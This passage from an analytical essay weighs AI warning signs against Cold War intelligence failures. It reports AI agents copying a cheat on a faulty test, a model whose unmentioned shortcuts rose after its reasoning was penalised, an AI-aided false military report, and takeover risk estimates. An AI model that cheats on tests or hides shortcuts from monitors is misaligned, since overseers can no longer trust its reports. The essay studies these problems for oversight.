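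Incidents that share a cause can still be dangerous, although counting them can overstate the danger. The alert messages of November 1983 had an innocent explanation, the Able Archer exercise. Vaid's faulty test explains the agents' cheating but does not excuse it, because they really broke the rule. Their tendency to copy one another is also dangerous in itself, and testing them separately can miss it. A company that tested the same agents only one at a time would have found 7 per cent cheating and might have thought a large team safe.

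Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so it is unclear how often such outbreaks occur in ordinary work. The networks' effect on their agents was also temporary, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved to a second problem.

### A sign that training removed

An indicator can also stop working because somebody has tried to get rid of it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which engineers accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but unmentioned ones rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

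Anyone who watched only the written reasoning would have thought the model had improved a lot. But training had weakened the link between taking a shortcut and writing about it, so reasoning that mentioned no shortcuts was now weaker evidence that the model wasn't taking them. This is a false negative, the opposite of RYAN's usual error. It is closer to the radio silence of the Japanese carriers in 1941, except that nobody at Google meant to hide anything.

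Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This policy keeps the reasoning useful as an indicator for longer, but Google has to tolerate some alarming text. A company that wanted fewer worrying reports could easily penalise such text and end up with a model that is harder to monitor. Summerfield and colleagues warned against reading too much into reasoning that mentions deception, and the Google result is a reason for the same caution when reasoning doesn't mention it.

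### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An AI system had helped to write it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Because AI helped to produce the false warning rather than being its subject, the case is closer to Petrov's than to lists of signs for loss of control.

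An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence connected with the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and called off the operation (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*).

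CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the episode "almost started a war". The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) noted that CNN did not say what the ship was really carrying or where it was going. Boarding a Chinese ship by mistake would have been a serious provocation, but nothing published shows how Beijing would have responded. Biddle's claim that the incident could have led to human extinction goes far beyond the evidence. His argument that it received too little attention while people worried about rogue AI is better supported.

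The officials caught the error because the report was wrong about a fact and they could check it against the original material. Checking would have helped much less with RYAN, whose observations were mostly true. The two cases do share one weakness. KGB officers left their own doubts out of their reports, and the standard format of the American report apparently made a chatbot's guess look like ordinary intelligence. A line saying that AI had identified the cargo, and from which documents, might have prompted someone to check before the aircraft took off.

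### What the KGB could not test

Soviet analysts could not rerun November 1983 with the same messages and a different American president to see which signs depended on his intentions. AI researchers can run this kind of test. Vaid showed agents an identical cheat and changed only its label, in one of 17 experiments that involved 20,111 agents in all. Researchers can also measure how often a sign appears in models with no known bad goal, which gives them the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

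The numerator is harder to estimate, because nobody has a confirmed schemer to study. But researchers can train a model to hide an ability and then see how often their tests expose it. The experiment in which a model gave wrong answers on instruction was poor evidence that models hide their abilities unprompted, but it could still be useful for checking whether tests detect hidden abilities.

If a model recognises a type of test, repeating the test a thousand times will only make the misleading result more precise. Results also depend on the set-up. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

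Some outside evaluators now work inside the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff members access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, but they set the scope of the work jointly with OpenAI, which may remove confidential information and ask for delays.

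The Warsaw Pact's nearest equivalent to an evaluator inside an AI company was Rainer Rupp, the Stasi's spy in Brussels, who could report only in secret that he saw no preparations for war. An evaluator can ask for data, question engineers and publish a disagreement. This access is a real advantage over 1983, though it did not settle whether Anthropic had crossed its research threshold in July. It also covers only companies that agree to it, so an American evaluator inside Anthropic can tell Washington nothing about a secret project in China.

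### A base rate that changes

Decades of peace between the nuclear powers at least make a very high base rate of attack unlikely. The history of AI is a much weaker guide to the risk of a takeover. No AI system has seized power from humans, but until recently none could have come close. The harmlessness of earlier models is weak evidence about a new model if it can do things they could not.

Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano opened his Toronto lectures by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would run the world in pursuit of their own goals, and that people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He puts the risk for the coming year alone at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. In an interview published by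 Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gave a one-in-three chance that an AI powerful enough to overthrow a government would exist within a year if nothing slows development.

These are one expert's judgements, and there is no past record to check them against. If no takeover occurs in 2027, that won't prove him wrong, because he considers that the more likely outcome. But the lack of a record is no reason to assume the risk is small, and he has spent years on the problem.

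He also gives a reason to expect warnings to be least clear when people most need them. Gibbs reports that an AI system resisting control could recruit human allies and spread confusion, so that ordinary people could not tell whether AI was the problem or a government or company was abusing it. A government that waited for unmistakable signs might then wait too long. The same confusion could lead a government to blame an AI system for sabotage that people had carried out.

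### The cost of a pause and the cost of an attack

Yuri Andropov could have applied Christiano's argument to American missiles, and it would have justified putting more officers on watch but not launching a first strike. Whether the argument is sound for AI also depends largely on what people do in response to it.

Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms for now. If the chance of an AI takeover is 10 per cent, as he estimates, and a pause would prevent it, a pause is worthwhile as long as a needless one would do less than a ninth as much harm as a takeover. Someone who thinks the risk is a hundred times smaller could still favour a pause if a needless one would do less than about a thousandth as much harm as a takeover. A pause might remove only part of the danger, in which case it would have to do less harm to be worthwhile. Companies would lose sales, patients might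 wait longer for new medicines, and a less careful developer might take the lead. But companies can end a pause when better evidence arrives, whereas a nuclear strike is irreversible.

For a precaution like this, those who most fear missed warnings have the stronger case, but that does not mean researchers should count weak results as strong ones. Summerfield and colleagues argued that scientists should assess evidence without regard to how alarming it is, because exaggeration leads to groupthink and eventually damages the whole field's credibility. They were responding to the view that, with so much at stake, any sign of scheming should count as evidence. Their standard is compatible with taking precautions, since a government can act on a 1 per cent risk without anyone telling it that the risk is 50 per cent.

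The case for early action is much weaker when the action is sabotaging a rival state's AI project. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of war that RYAN was meant to detect, and even a cyberattack might look to the victim like the start of a larger attack. The attacking government would also have to judge the project's purpose from outside, without evaluators or repeated tests.

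Security precautions at AI companies could also easily look like preparations for a bid for dominance. Patel summarises Christiano's argument that companies should pause until they can protect their models' weights and research secrets, since China might otherwise steal a superintelligent system and leave them unable to slow down. If a leading laboratory took this sensible advice, a foreign intelligence service would see new guards, restricted staff and sudden secrecy, which are among the signs of such a bid under the sabotage proposal. The company's government could announce the measures beforehand, as Washington and Moscow learned to do with large military exercises, though it would have to leave out details that could help thieves.
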